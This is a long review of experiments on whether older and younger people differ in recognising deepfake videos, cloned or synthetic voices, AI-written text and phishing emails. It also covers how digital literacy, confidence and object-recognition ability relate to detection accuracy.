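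Most experiments prevent people from using some of the strategies that older viewers describe. Cooke and colleagues removed captions, comments and any chance to check the source, so that participants had to rely on their eyes and ears. If older people depend more on who posted a video and who vouches for it, such a test will underestimate their ability to detect fakes. But it could also overestimate that ability, because a fraudster can fake a source or an endorsement too.

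### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is probably the number of clips. Somoray and colleagues found that studies used anywhere from one deepfake to 100 pairs of fake and authentic clips, with measures too varied to compare easily. When a test has only one fake, or even four, a single unusual clip can decide the result. The scoring matters almost as much, because a tendency to answer "real" can look like skill in one test and gullibility in another.

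Even so, a tendency to answer "real" probably isn't the whole explanation. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) scored viewers on how closely their answers matched the truth, with 0 meaning guessing and 1 a perfect score, so favouring one answer doesn't in itself raise the score. For videos of people aged 18 to 29, viewers of the same age scored only 0.15, while older viewers did about as well as guessing, with 0.04 for those aged 30 to 49 and −0.02 for those aged 50 and over.

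People may find it easier to judge faces of their own age, which would put older viewers at a disadvantage when most of the clips show young people. But viewers under 30 did better than those aged 30 to 49 even on videos of people aged 30 to 49, so this cannot fully explain the gap.

In Doss and colleagues' experiment, people who drew on their familiarity with a speaker's views were 38 to 48 points more likely to recognise an authentic clip. Older viewers may therefore have an advantage with public figures they have followed for decades, but not with strangers.

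Sound could explain why age gaps are larger in some experiments than in others. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), which tested video with sound, also reports that older participants were less accurate, and it reports no reliable difference by computer skills. But sound does not explain Lewis and colleagues' result, which remains an exception.

Many studies also have too few older participants to show whether age matters. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had 1,901 students, with an average age of 20, judge 70 clips each. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found that most demographic characteristics did not reliably predict accuracy, but they tested each of two sets of videos with 100 people. An experiment of that size would miss an age effect as strong as the one Cooke and colleagues found about half the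 time.

The age comparisons also rely mostly on altered footage of real people, such as face swaps and lip-syncs. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) tested newer kinds of fake, including clips from Google's video generator Veo 3, and found that viewers were 60% accurate on average. They often mistook genuine nature footage for AI. Nature clips have no familiar face or voice to check, so an age gap measured with face swaps may not apply to them.

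## Can older listeners tell a synthetic voice from a human one?

People over about 55 are worse than people under 40 at telling computer-generated speech from human speech, at least with voices from an older Google system. Hearing loss doesn't seem to be the main reason. The age gap may be smaller for voice clones, because listeners of every age find them hard to tell from real voices. Much less is known about how well older people can detect a clone of a relative's voice, which is the case that matters most in fraud.

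### Does hearing loss explain the age gap?

Many people over 50 have lost some sensitivity to high-pitched sounds, especially above 4 kHz (4,000 vibrations per second). Computer-generated speech also appears to contain less detail in that range. Younger listeners might therefore catch fakes by noticing a difference that older listeners can't hear. If so, removing all sound above 4 kHz should make younger listeners do as badly as older ones.

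Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function...*, tested this with 58 people aged 22 to 38 and 60 people aged 54 to 79. Each person listened online to 80 sentences, half spoken by ten humans and half by ten voices from WaveNet, a Google text-to-speech system. Herrmann and Cui matched the computer voices to the human ones in pitch and speed. About half of each age group heard the full sound, and the rest heard it without frequencies above 4 kHz.

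After each sentence, participants typed what they heard and then judged whether the voice was human or computer-generated. The analysis included only sentences that a participant had typed correctly, so the results don't reflect trouble understanding the words.

The older group was worse at telling synthetic voices from human ones (lower d′) with or without the high frequencies, and removing them had no reliable effect on either group's d′. Participants were less likely to mistake a WaveNet voice for a human one when the high frequencies were missing. A traditional phone line also cuts off most sound above about 3.4 kHz, so the age gap would probably persist over the phone.

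Older people might have forgotten how the voice sounded while they typed the sentence, so Herrmann and Cui had another 53 people judge the voice before typing. The age gap was about the same.

These results make high-frequency hearing loss an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out other effects of hearing loss. Herrmann and Cui excluded people who used hearing aids, and the older group's estimated hearing was close to normal on average. People with more serious hearing loss may have further difficulties, like the hard-of-hearing viewers who wrongly doubted many genuine videos in Pasternak and colleagues' experiment.

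### Hearing emotion in a voice

Another possible cause is prosody, the melody, rhythm and stress of speech. Computer-generated speech can have less varied prosody than human speech, and older adults are on average worse at recognising emotions from prosody. Herrmann and Cui gave two tasks to 75 people aged 23 to 37 and 86 people aged 55 to 79. One was a shorter version of the same voice test. In the other, participants heard an actor say neutral words in seven tones, such as angry, sad or pleasantly surprised, and chose the emotion.

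The age gap in the voice test had a Cohen's d (a different measure from d′) of 1.0, meaning the groups' average sensitivities were one standard deviation apart. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen younger listener would outscore a randomly chosen older one about 76% of the time.

Greater trust among older listeners can't fully explain this gap. The older group mistook WaveNet voices for human ones more often than the younger group did, but they were no more likely to judge real human voices to be human.

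Participants who were better at recognising emotions were also better at recognising computer voices. This was true within each age group, even after Herrmann and Cui controlled for hearing and experience with voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Skill at recognising emotions statistically accounted for part of the age difference, but age was still directly linked to performance. Experience with voice assistants did not predict how well participants recognised computer voices, and the two age groups reported similar amounts of it.

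This is only a correlation, and people who concentrate well would probably do better on both tasks. Herrmann and Cui also point out that their emotion task can't separate hearing prosody from understanding emotion. A stronger test would vary the prosody of the computer voices and check whether the age gap changes.

The age of the voices is a bigger limitation. WaveNet dates from 2016 (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*), and Google has released newer voices since Herrmann and Cui collected their data. If newer systems reproduce prosody better, younger listeners may lose much of their advantage, which would narrow the gap without any improvement among older listeners.

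One small experiment suggests that emotion and tone of voice may already be poor guides to whether a speaker is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people relied on these cues to judge 16 recordings of scam calls, some by humans and some AI-generated, and got only 37.5% right. Newer systems can increasingly imitate both cues.

Two other studies found an age gap, as Herrmann and Cui did. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* describes an experiment with German speakers aged 18 to 64 in which older adults were less likely to detect AI-generated audio. Cooke and colleagues found the same in North America, though most of their listeners performed close to chance.

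### An online game with no age trend

Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age in the 2026 round of their listening game, in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements. This seems to contradict the findings above, but their age comparison covers only players aged 18 to 49, while Herrmann and Cui's older group started at 54. The game therefore can't show whether people over 50 do worse than younger players. Age also made little difference among younger adults in the portrait game, where people in their thirties did almost as well as people in their twenties.

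*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) found that accuracy fell with age in the 2021 round of the game, and that native English speakers had an advantage but IT professionals did not. By 2026 the native speakers' advantage had disappeared, though players who gave themselves the top score for IT skill did about 4 percentage points better than everyone else. Newer fakes may have fewer flaws that practised listeners can catch, but people chose to join both rounds, so the mix of players may also have changed.

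Players found out after every clip whether they were right. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15 rounds. It levelled off after about 20 rounds. Practice with feedback probably helped, although weaker players may also have given up sooner. Only 136 people were still playing at round 50.

Müller and Choong's automated detector was right 94.5% of the time on the same clips, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its accuracy was lower, 83.7%, on fakes from systems that build speech piece by piece, as a chatbot builds a sentence. Those fakes were also among the hardest for people to detect.

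### Are listeners more suspicious, or worse at hearing fakes?

Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious since 2021 but no worse at telling fake voices from real ones. But their overall percentages show a fall in d′, which measures that ability, as well as a shift in c, which measures listeners' bias towards answering "fake" or "real".

| Year | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | z (hits) | z (false alarms) | d′ | c |
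|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 0.61 | −0.60 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.56 | −0.36 | 0.92 | −0.10 |

With a sensitivity (d′) of 0.92 and no bias, the 2026 players would have accepted about 68% of the real clips. Lower sensitivity therefore accounts for about 5 points of the fall from 72.7% to 64.1%, and greater suspicion accounts for the other 3.6 points.

The recordings changed between 2021 and 2026, so a lower d′ doesn't show that people's hearing or judgement has declined. In 2026, players caught 76.8% of the fakes from one family of freely available systems but only 61.3% of the commercial ones. For commercial fakes alone, d′ would be about 0.65. The 2021 players might have done just as badly with these recordings. Playing the old clips to new listeners would show whether people have changed.

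The rise in suspicion may also have come from the recordings rather than a change in public attitudes. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 people on the same day. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices and judged 81% of the human recordings to be human. The other heard them mixed with voice clones and judged only 62% to be human.

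That difference of 19 points is more than twice the drop between the two rounds of the game. Listeners seem to start doubting real voices when they hear them alongside good fakes, even if nothing has changed outside the study. Müller and Choong's results are therefore weak evidence that people have become more suspicious of real speech in everyday life.

### How convincing are voice clones?

Lavan and colleagues' participants could hardly distinguish the clones from human voices. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. Their d′ was only 0.10 for the clones, compared with 1.30 for the generic AI voices. In a further experiment that mixed all three kinds of voice, d′ for the clones was again close to zero, at 0.13.

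Unlike some AI-generated faces, the clones were not hyperrealistic, meaning they did not seem more human than real people. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, including the human ones, which may have made the task harder than with ordinary recordings. However, a scammer can also edit a clone before using it.

Listeners did somewhat better in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The study used ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool to clone 220 people's voices from two short recordings each, then asked 300 listeners whether single clips were real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.73 and a response bias (c) of about 0.09, a slight lean towards answering "real". They did better with longer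 clips and with spontaneous speech than with short, scripted clips.

These scores are near the lower end of the usual range. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many experiments find an accuracy of 60% to 80%. The lowest figure it reports is 16%, for recordings that combine real and fake speech.

Barrington and colleagues also tested whether clones sound like the people they imitate. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both had the same speaker. Nobody told them that some voices might be AI-generated, which makes this test closer to an unexpected phone call. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that judgement for only 11% of pairs from two similar-sounding people, so listeners weren't just answering "same" every time.

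Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), which used the voices of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same person, they judged the voices to be from different people in 41% of their answers. They made the same mistake in 31% of their answers when both recordings were real, so the clones were only 10 percentage points less convincing. The recordings came from interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice may vary a lot from one occasion to another.

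Age had no reliable effect on either task in Barrington and colleagues' experiment, which included listeners aged 18 to 77. For the "real or AI" task, the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a steady decline in accuracy of more than about 4 percentage points over 40 years. But the listeners' average age was 35, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap that appears only in old age. The other clone experiments provide even less evidence about old age. Lavan and colleagues tested nobody over 65, and only six of the listeners who reported their age in Tang and Groh's experiment were 65 or older.

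Even so, the age gap could well be smaller for clones than for WaveNet voices. When young people can barely tell real from fake, older people can't do much worse, as with the hand-edited photographs. If so, younger people have little reason to feel safer than older people when they hear a good clone.

### Do people recognise a clone of someone they know?

Listeners in most of these experiments judged the voices of strangers or public figures, but a voice-clone scam often imitates someone the victim knows well. Knowing the speaker could help a victim detect the clone, because a parent might notice that a child's accent or rhythm is slightly wrong. It could also make the clone more convincing, since a listener who recognizes the voice may stop listening for flaws.

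For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025), Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. They asked 47 of these people to rate recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's voice, and asked 47 strangers to rate the same voices. People who knew the speaker rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. The strangers tended to rate the clones higher.

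Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning may make accents and ways of speaking more uniform, which strangers like but friends notice. This fits with *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025). However, a listener could rate a clone as less trustworthy without recognising it as a fake, for example by blaming the phone line when a friend sounds a little odd.

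*Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) tested whether people could detect a clone of a university professor's voice. Participants aged 18 to 64 detected the fake recordings only 37% of the time on average. Students who knew the professor's voice well seem to have done better, but the researchers note that these students may also have been more motivated.

Familiarity can also mislead listeners. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* reports that listeners judging celebrity voices relied on subjective impressions rather than on the voice alone. The researchers planned to test the voices of family and friends next.

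None of these experiments shows whether older people are better or worse than younger people at recognising a clone of someone they know. Grandparents may have heard a grandchild's voice for 20 years, which should help. But if they are worse at hearing prosody, they may not notice when a clone gets the grandchild's way of speaking wrong. Researchers could test this by cloning people's voices with their permission and playing real and cloned phone messages to their parents and grandparents.

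A test of whether older listeners can tell a synthetic voice from a human one should include distressed speech. People sound different when they are crying or frightened, so a relative might excuse flaws that would seem suspicious in a calm conversation.

### Clones can be easier to understand

A clone can also be easier to understand than the person it imitates. *Voice clones are easier to understand in noise than their human originals* (Adank and Wang, 2026) compared ten human voices with clones of them. Eighty listeners heard 80 sentences, half spoken by humans and half by clones, at four levels of background noise. The clones were up to 13.4% more intelligible.

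According to AIP's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), Adank and Wang repeated the experiment with elderly volunteers, and voice clones were again easier to understand than human voices. The same was true for American listeners and for speech filtered to imitate a cochlear implant. The researchers examined more than 100 acoustic measurements but still don't know why.

In Herrmann and Cui's study, participants transcribed sentences spoken by WaveNet's synthetic voices slightly more accurately than sentences spoken by humans, even without background noise. This advantage didn't differ reliably between age groups.

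This could be very useful for people with hearing loss, for example if a phone could make callers' speech clearer. It could also help a scammer, because an older person who often struggles to follow phone calls might find a cloned voice unusually easy to understand. These experiments did not test whether that clarity makes the caller more believable. Unusual clarity could be a warning sign, but a good phone connection would produce many false alarms.

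Some voices are harder to clone convincingly. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) summarizes an experiment with six people with healthy voices and six with dysphonia, a condition that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. Listeners had trouble detecting clones of the healthy voices but were better at detecting the dysphonic clones. In background noise, the dysphonic clones were easier to understand than the real speakers, apparently because the cloning system smoothed out some of the roughness.

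A clone of an older relative's hoarse voice may therefore be easier to detect than a clone of a healthy grandchild's voice. Scams that imitate a grandchild will usually use the kind of voice that cloning systems copy well.

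## Are younger people better at recognising AI-written text and scam messages?

Younger adults don't seem to be better than older adults at recognising AI-written text, mainly because people of all ages do little better than guessing. They don't seem to be better at telling true news from false either. The evidence is different for phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away personal details. When researchers sent simulated phishing emails to people's own inboxes, older people usually fell for them more often.

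### Authorship, truth and fraud

Whether AI wrote a message, whether its claims are true, and whether the sender is trying to defraud the reader are separate questions. A bank may use a language model to draft a genuine fraud warning, and a criminal may write a fake one without AI. In Temple University's account of an experiment on AI-written text, the psychologist Jason Chein warns against assuming that whatever comes from an AI is fictitious.

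*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked participants to judge whether news texts were written by a human or an AI, and whether they were real or fake. On both questions, participants rated human-written and AI-written texts almost identically, and texts from none of the six language models stood out as artificial. People who said they knew more about fake news were somewhat better at both judgements. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 it declined and participants increasingly answered "fake", so a long test may measure tiredness as well as skill.

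### Teenagers and AI-written messages

One experiment appears to show that people get better at detecting AI text with age and that knowing about AI makes them worse at it. Ramu, Jain and Jain (2024), in *Generation Z's Ability to Discriminate Between AI-generated and Human-Authored Text on Discord*, tested 335 members of a science education group on the chat platform Discord. Each person judged ten short messages about hobbies, some written by humans and some by GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI offered in 2023.

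Almost all the participants were aged 13 to 18, and nobody was older than 23, so the results can't show how young people compare with older generations. Accuracy rose with age within this range, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

The finding about knowledge of AI is also weaker than it sounds. Participants who said they thoroughly understood AI recognised 49% of the AI-written messages, about the same as everyone else. They did worse only on the human-written messages, recognising 39%. The best score on those messages, 67%, came from participants who had never heard of this kind of AI, but there were only two of them.

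Ramu and colleagues suggest that the self-rated experts were overconfident, but their statistical test compares people's average familiarity with AI to their average number of correct answers, so it can't show whether the two are related. The choice of messages may matter more, because the human-written ones used careful prose and ordinary grammar, which teenagers may not expect from a real person on Discord.

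### Adults up to their sixties

*How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 390 Japanese adults aged 22 to 69, half of whom were 49 or older. In January 2025, participants read eight comments on a government proposal, seven written by different AI systems and one by a person. They rated each comment on a seven-point scale from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely human-like".

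Participants correctly identified 43.7% of the AI-written comments, about the same as the 43% expected from random guessing. Chance was below 50% because the researchers counted the midpoint of the seven-point scale as wrong, leaving only three correct options.

Age had no reliable effect on accuracy. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they explained their judgements, and the estimated effect of age was compatible with zero in every group. In two of the groups, however, the margin of error was wide enough to include a large decline with age. Accuracy varied much more between AI systems, from 56% for Claude 3.5 to 25% for ChatGPT-o1. The experiment included only one human-written comment, so it can't give a good estimate of sensitivity (d′).

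Other experiments also found little difference by age. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, 2023) reports that most of 3,002 participants in the United States, Germany and China were guessing. According to *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, age was not reliably related to text detection in that study, which included people aged 18 to 64. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged personal profiles with 50% to 52% accuracy. Zaitsu and colleagues note that no demographic group did better than the others.

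Scores this close to guessing leave little room for an age gap, as with the hand-edited photographs, so these results don't prove that age is irrelevant. A gap could still appear among people who have learned to detect AI text, as some clearly have. Zaitsu and colleagues describe an experiment in which frequent users of language models misclassified only one of 300 articles. In Zaitsu and colleagues' own data, however, people who used language models more often were not reliably more accurate.

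### Reasoning, phone use and practice

Chein's team at Temple University had 194 people judge whether a human or AI wrote social media posts of about 50 words, and average accuracy was 57%. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better. Heavier users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI-written posts for human ones, perhaps because exposure had made AI writing seem normal.

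If both links hold generally, older readers would be at a disadvantage because the ability to solve unfamiliar problems tends to decline with age, but younger people's heavier phone use could offset some of their advantage. These are only correlations, though, and phone use may go with some other trait that makes people worse at the task.

Practice with feedback seems to help at least some readers. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 255 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.5% for those who learned only at the end.

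Without feedback, participants made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. They tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and feedback made this assumption less common. Age did not reliably predict accuracy, with or without feedback. Although the oldest participant was 80, the average age was 24, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether feedback helps older people.

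### Judging whether news is true

Older people do at least as well as younger people in some experiments on false news. *Aging in an “Infodemic”* (Pehlivanoglu, Lighthall and colleagues, 2022) compared 243 people aged 61 to 87 with 265 undergraduates aged 18 to 35. Each person read 12 full-length articles, half of them fake, and decided whether each was real. About half of each age group read about COVID-19 and the rest about everyday subjects such as crime and politics. The researchers varied the news outlet shown with each article so that participants couldn't rely on a reputable name.

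| Group | Everyday news: real accepted | Everyday news: fake caught | COVID-19 news: real accepted | COVID-19 news: fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 61–87 | 72% | 85% | 81% | 77% |
| Aged 18–35 | 68% | 83% | 81% | 74% |

These averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.6 for the older group and 1.4 to 1.5 for the younger group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were much better at judging truth than people usually are at judging AI authorship. The articles date from 2020 or earlier, before AI-written news was common, but there is no obvious reason a false claim would be easier to believe if a machine wrote it.

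The older participants may have been unusually capable for their age. Some came from university contact lists, they all completed a 90-minute online study, and they scored about the same as the students on a short reasoning test. Their results may therefore overstate how well older people in general would do.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues conclude that people become more vulnerable to false news only in very old age. Within the older group, greater age was associated with worse detection of fake COVID-19 stories, but only among people who scored low on the reasoning test. For everyday fake stories, this association appeared only among people in a more positive mood. The researchers added these analyses at the request of peer reviewers, and each result depends on a combination of several factors, so another sample may well show a different pattern.

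Younger adults may be more sceptical when they know information comes from an AI system, though this protects them only if the information is wrong. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* compared 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77, who read answers to questions about topics such as health and cooking. People aged 18 to 26 trusted the system least and rated its answers as less accurate.

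### Why older people shared more false news in 2016

During the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook users over 65 shared more links to fake-news sites than younger users did. On Twitter, a small group of "supersharers", many of them over 50, posted about 80% of the fake news.

This doesn't necessarily mean older people were worse at recognising it. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite research on headlines from the same election in which older people were better at telling true from false, and a reanalysis of two other experiments that found the same pattern.

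Older people may have shared more fake news partly because they saw more of it. Their Twitter feeds contained more than any other age group's, so they would have shared more in total even if they shared the same proportion of what they saw. People can also share a story because it supports their side, without checking or caring whether it is true. Differences in digital literacy could contribute too. And when a few people produce most of the posts, the total is a poor guide to how a typical older user behaves.

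### The Reuters and Harvard test

In 2025, Reuters and Harvard phishing researcher Fred Heiding tested nine AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers. The volunteers came from a large community for older people in southern California and a computer club in northern California. They had agreed to receive emails for a study of behaviour, and Heiding sent each volunteer several of the nine. About 11% clicked on a link, which led to a harmless page explaining the test.

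Only about 12 people clicked, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 6% to 18%. The sample was also unlikely to be typical, since members of a computer club may know more about phishing than other people their age. On the other hand, the reporters had picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to deceive people, as a criminal might.

The test shows that some older people will click on an AI-written phishing email. It included no younger people and no human-written emails, so it can't show that older people are more vulnerable than younger people or that AI made the emails more effective. Reuters reports that in Heiding's earlier research, emails from ChatGPT were about as effective as human-written ones at getting university students to click. Repeating that comparison with people of different ages would be useful.

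The security company Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the test emails its clients sent to employees succeeded. That figure can't serve as the missing comparison because it is a share of emails, whereas the 11% is a share of people, each of whom received several emails. If each volunteer had received three emails and the 12 who clicked had each done so once, fewer than 4% of the emails would have succeeded.

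A click doesn't prove that someone believed the message. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on an offer of discounts for older people even though he didn't need one, and later couldn't explain why. Some people may click out of curiosity and stop before giving any information. The test didn't measure how many volunteers would have gone on to lose money.

### Phishing emails in people's own inboxes

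Field experiments that include both younger and older people provide better evidence on age. In *Age Related Vulnerabilities to Social Engineering Attacks*, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to internet users aged 18 to 37 and 62 to 89 over 21 days. The emails covered subjects such as health, money and the law, and used different forms of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or claims of scarcity. Older women were the most susceptible, and older people were less aware than younger people of how susceptible they were.

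*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer version with 182 adults aged 18 to 90. Participants received two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days, without knowing that the emails were part of the study. The researchers recorded whether each person ever opened one, clicked on a link or submitted information. Older people scored higher on susceptibility, even after the researchers adjusted for education, income and computer knowledge.

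The score has a weakness, because opening an email is not the same as falling for it. Someone who reads every message carefully could have a higher score than someone who rarely checks their inbox. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* describes evidence that younger users are more likely to make early mistakes, such as opening the email, while older users are more likely to make later ones, such as visiting the fake website. If so, adding the stages together could hide the age difference in the later mistakes, which matter most.

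Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also gave the same people a laboratory test, in which they rated 20 phishing emails and 20 safe ones for suspiciousness. Older participants were worse at telling them apart, which makes it harder to argue that they simply opened more of their mail. The age difference was largest among people who had both poorer working memory and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Only 46 participants carried the variant, so this result needs repeating.

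Performance in the laboratory was only weakly related to behaviour at home (a correlation of −0.21), so one score accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other.

### When younger people do worse

Some other laboratory tests have found that younger people are more vulnerable. PsyPost's *Younger, more extroverted and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable* describes an experiment in which Dawn Sarno and colleagues asked 1,000 people recruited through Amazon to tell phishing emails from genuine ones. In another study, cited by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, people browsed safe and fake websites, and young adults were more likely to give away sensitive information.

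Recruitment may explain part of this disagreement, since older people who take paid online surveys, like those who joined the portrait game, are probably more used to the internet than most people their age. The instructions may also matter, because older people may be good at spotting phishing emails when told to look for them but still be more likely than younger people to act on an unexpected one at home.

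Field results also differ between organisations. According to *A review of organization-oriented phishing research*, older people were more vulnerable in several companies, but not among users at companies that develop privacy technology. Among university students in the Emirates, those in later years of study were more likely to fall for phishing. Students a few years apart are unlikely to differ much in cognitive ageing, so other explanations, such as what each group uses email for, seem more plausible.

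### Messages that seem to come from someone familiar

Young people are vulnerable to phishing emails that appear to come from someone they know. In *When Trust Overrides Caution*, Lukins, Chitare and colleagues (2025) sent such an email to 20 people aged 18 to 25 and 21 people aged 65 or over. It linked to a fake website, where 65% of the younger group and 90% of the older group entered personal information.

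The groups differed by 25 points, but with so few people, a gap at least this big would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The high rate in both groups is more informative. Some participants noticed signs of a scam but dismissed them because they trusted the apparent sender and believed that a criminal couldn't impersonate someone they knew.

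## Does digital literacy protect people, or do other abilities matter more?

People who rate their digital skills highly are usually little or no better than others at recognising synthetic pictures and video. Digital literacy may help more with scam messages, which contain links, addresses and claims that a reader can check. Some visual and reasoning abilities predict detection better than digital literacy does, but they leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

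### Measures of digital literacy

Researchers have measured digital literacy by asking people whether they have heard of deepfakes, how often they use AI tools, or how skilled they think they are. Few have tested what people know or can do.

Awareness of deepfakes, proficiency with social media and heavy internet use did not predict success in Lewis and colleagues' experiment. Cooke and colleagues likewise found that familiarity with synthetic media made no reliable difference. However, everyone in Lewis and colleagues' warned group had just read an explanation of deepfakes, so earlier awareness could add little. Awareness may matter more when people get no warning. Washburn and colleagues cite a survey by the company iProov in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes.

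Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, asked 250 people in the United States, aged 18 to 45, seven questions, including how often they used AI, how well they understood image generators and how confident they were of spotting the images they produce. Each person's average answer had almost no relationship with how well they recognised AI-generated faces (a correlation of −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

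In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, Gauthier says that even technology training did not help. This claim goes beyond the data, because no participants received training. They were also recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, so few can have lacked basic digital skills. Digital literacy could still make a difference between a 75-year-old who is online every day and one who rarely is.

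Self-ratings were more closely related to accuracy in the portrait game. Among phone users, Kim and Kim found that accuracy correlated with exposure to AI (0.25) and with confidence in detecting it (0.41). Attitude towards AI made no difference there. In *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images*, however, people who put more trust in AI-generated answers were worse at recognising enhanced pictures. Self-rated IT skill made only a small difference in Müller and Choong's listening game.

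A narrower self-rating, of face recognition, may be more useful. *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory* reports that Taiwanese participants who said they had less trouble recognising faces in daily life were better at identifying real faces as real. But someone who answers "real" every time would also do well on real faces, so this result doesn't prove that these participants were better at telling real faces from AI-generated ones.

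Learning from corrected mistakes is more promising than general awareness. Feedback helped readers in the Czech text experiment, and *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares feedback with four other kinds of lesson.

### How much of the age gap do confidence and exposure explain?

Older phone users in the portrait game were less confident and had less exposure to AI. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an age gap in accuracy could come from such differences. For example, researchers estimate how much confidence changes with age, and how much accuracy changes with confidence among people of the same age. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect of age through confidence. The direct effect is the age gap that would remain if everyone had the same confidence, exposure and attitude.

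Kim and Kim give their results in standard deviations. Among women using phones, a one standard deviation increase in age was associated with a 0.354 decrease in confidence, and a one standard deviation increase in confidence was associated with a 0.309 increase in accuracy. The indirect effect of age on accuracy through confidence was therefore −0.354 × 0.309 = −0.109. For men, it was −0.243 × 0.239 = −0.058.

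For all phone users together, the direct effect of age was −0.397, and its indirect effects through confidence, exposure and attitude added up to −0.111. Those three factors therefore accounted for about 22% of the total effect of −0.508. The last column of the table applies each share to the 24-point gap in accuracy over 40 years.

| Route from age to accuracy | Effect | Share of total | Points over 40 years |
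|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.397 | 78% | 19 |
| Through confidence | −0.085 | 17% | 4 |
| Through exposure to AI | −0.026 | 5% | 1 |
| Through attitude to AI | about 0 | about 0% | about 0 |

Most of the indirect effect runs through confidence, which may be as much a result of ability as a cause. Participants rated their confidence on a single question after judging all the portraits. They had not yet seen their scores, but those who had struggled could probably tell. If age lowers accuracy and poor accuracy then lowers confidence, a mediation analysis can still produce an indirect effect like this one. Chow and colleagues also measured confidence with one question and found almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08).

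Excluding confidence, exposure to AI accounts for only about 1 of the 24 points. That figure may be too low, because a single question measures experience crudely, and measurement error usually shrinks an indirect effect. Even so, there is little reason here to think that older phone users would catch up just by seeing more AI-generated pictures.

Confidence doesn't explain much of the gap between older men and women either. The direct effect of age was −0.502 for women and −0.272 for men, a difference of 0.230. The effect of age through confidence differed by only 0.051.

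### Telling similar objects apart

Chow and colleagues found that object recognition, the ability to distinguish things that look alike, was a better predictor than digital literacy of how well people spot AI-generated faces. In one object recognition task, participants studied six unfamiliar computer-made objects and then picked them out from similar ones. In another, they saw an object for a second or less and then chose its match from three options. The face test showed a photograph and a face generated by StyleGAN side by side for 1.5 seconds, and participants chose the real one.

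People who did well on the face test tended to do well again a week later (a correlation of 0.70), so this is a fairly stable skill. Its correlation with object recognition was 0.22, and 0.20 in a second experiment with another 250 people, which accounts for only 4% or 5% of the differences in scores. But luck in short tests hides part of a real relationship, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the share at between 14% and 23%.

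Across both experiments, people in the top tenth for object recognition got 66.8% of the faces right, compared with 55.8% for people in the bottom tenth. The advantage is useful, but even the top group got about a third of the faces wrong.

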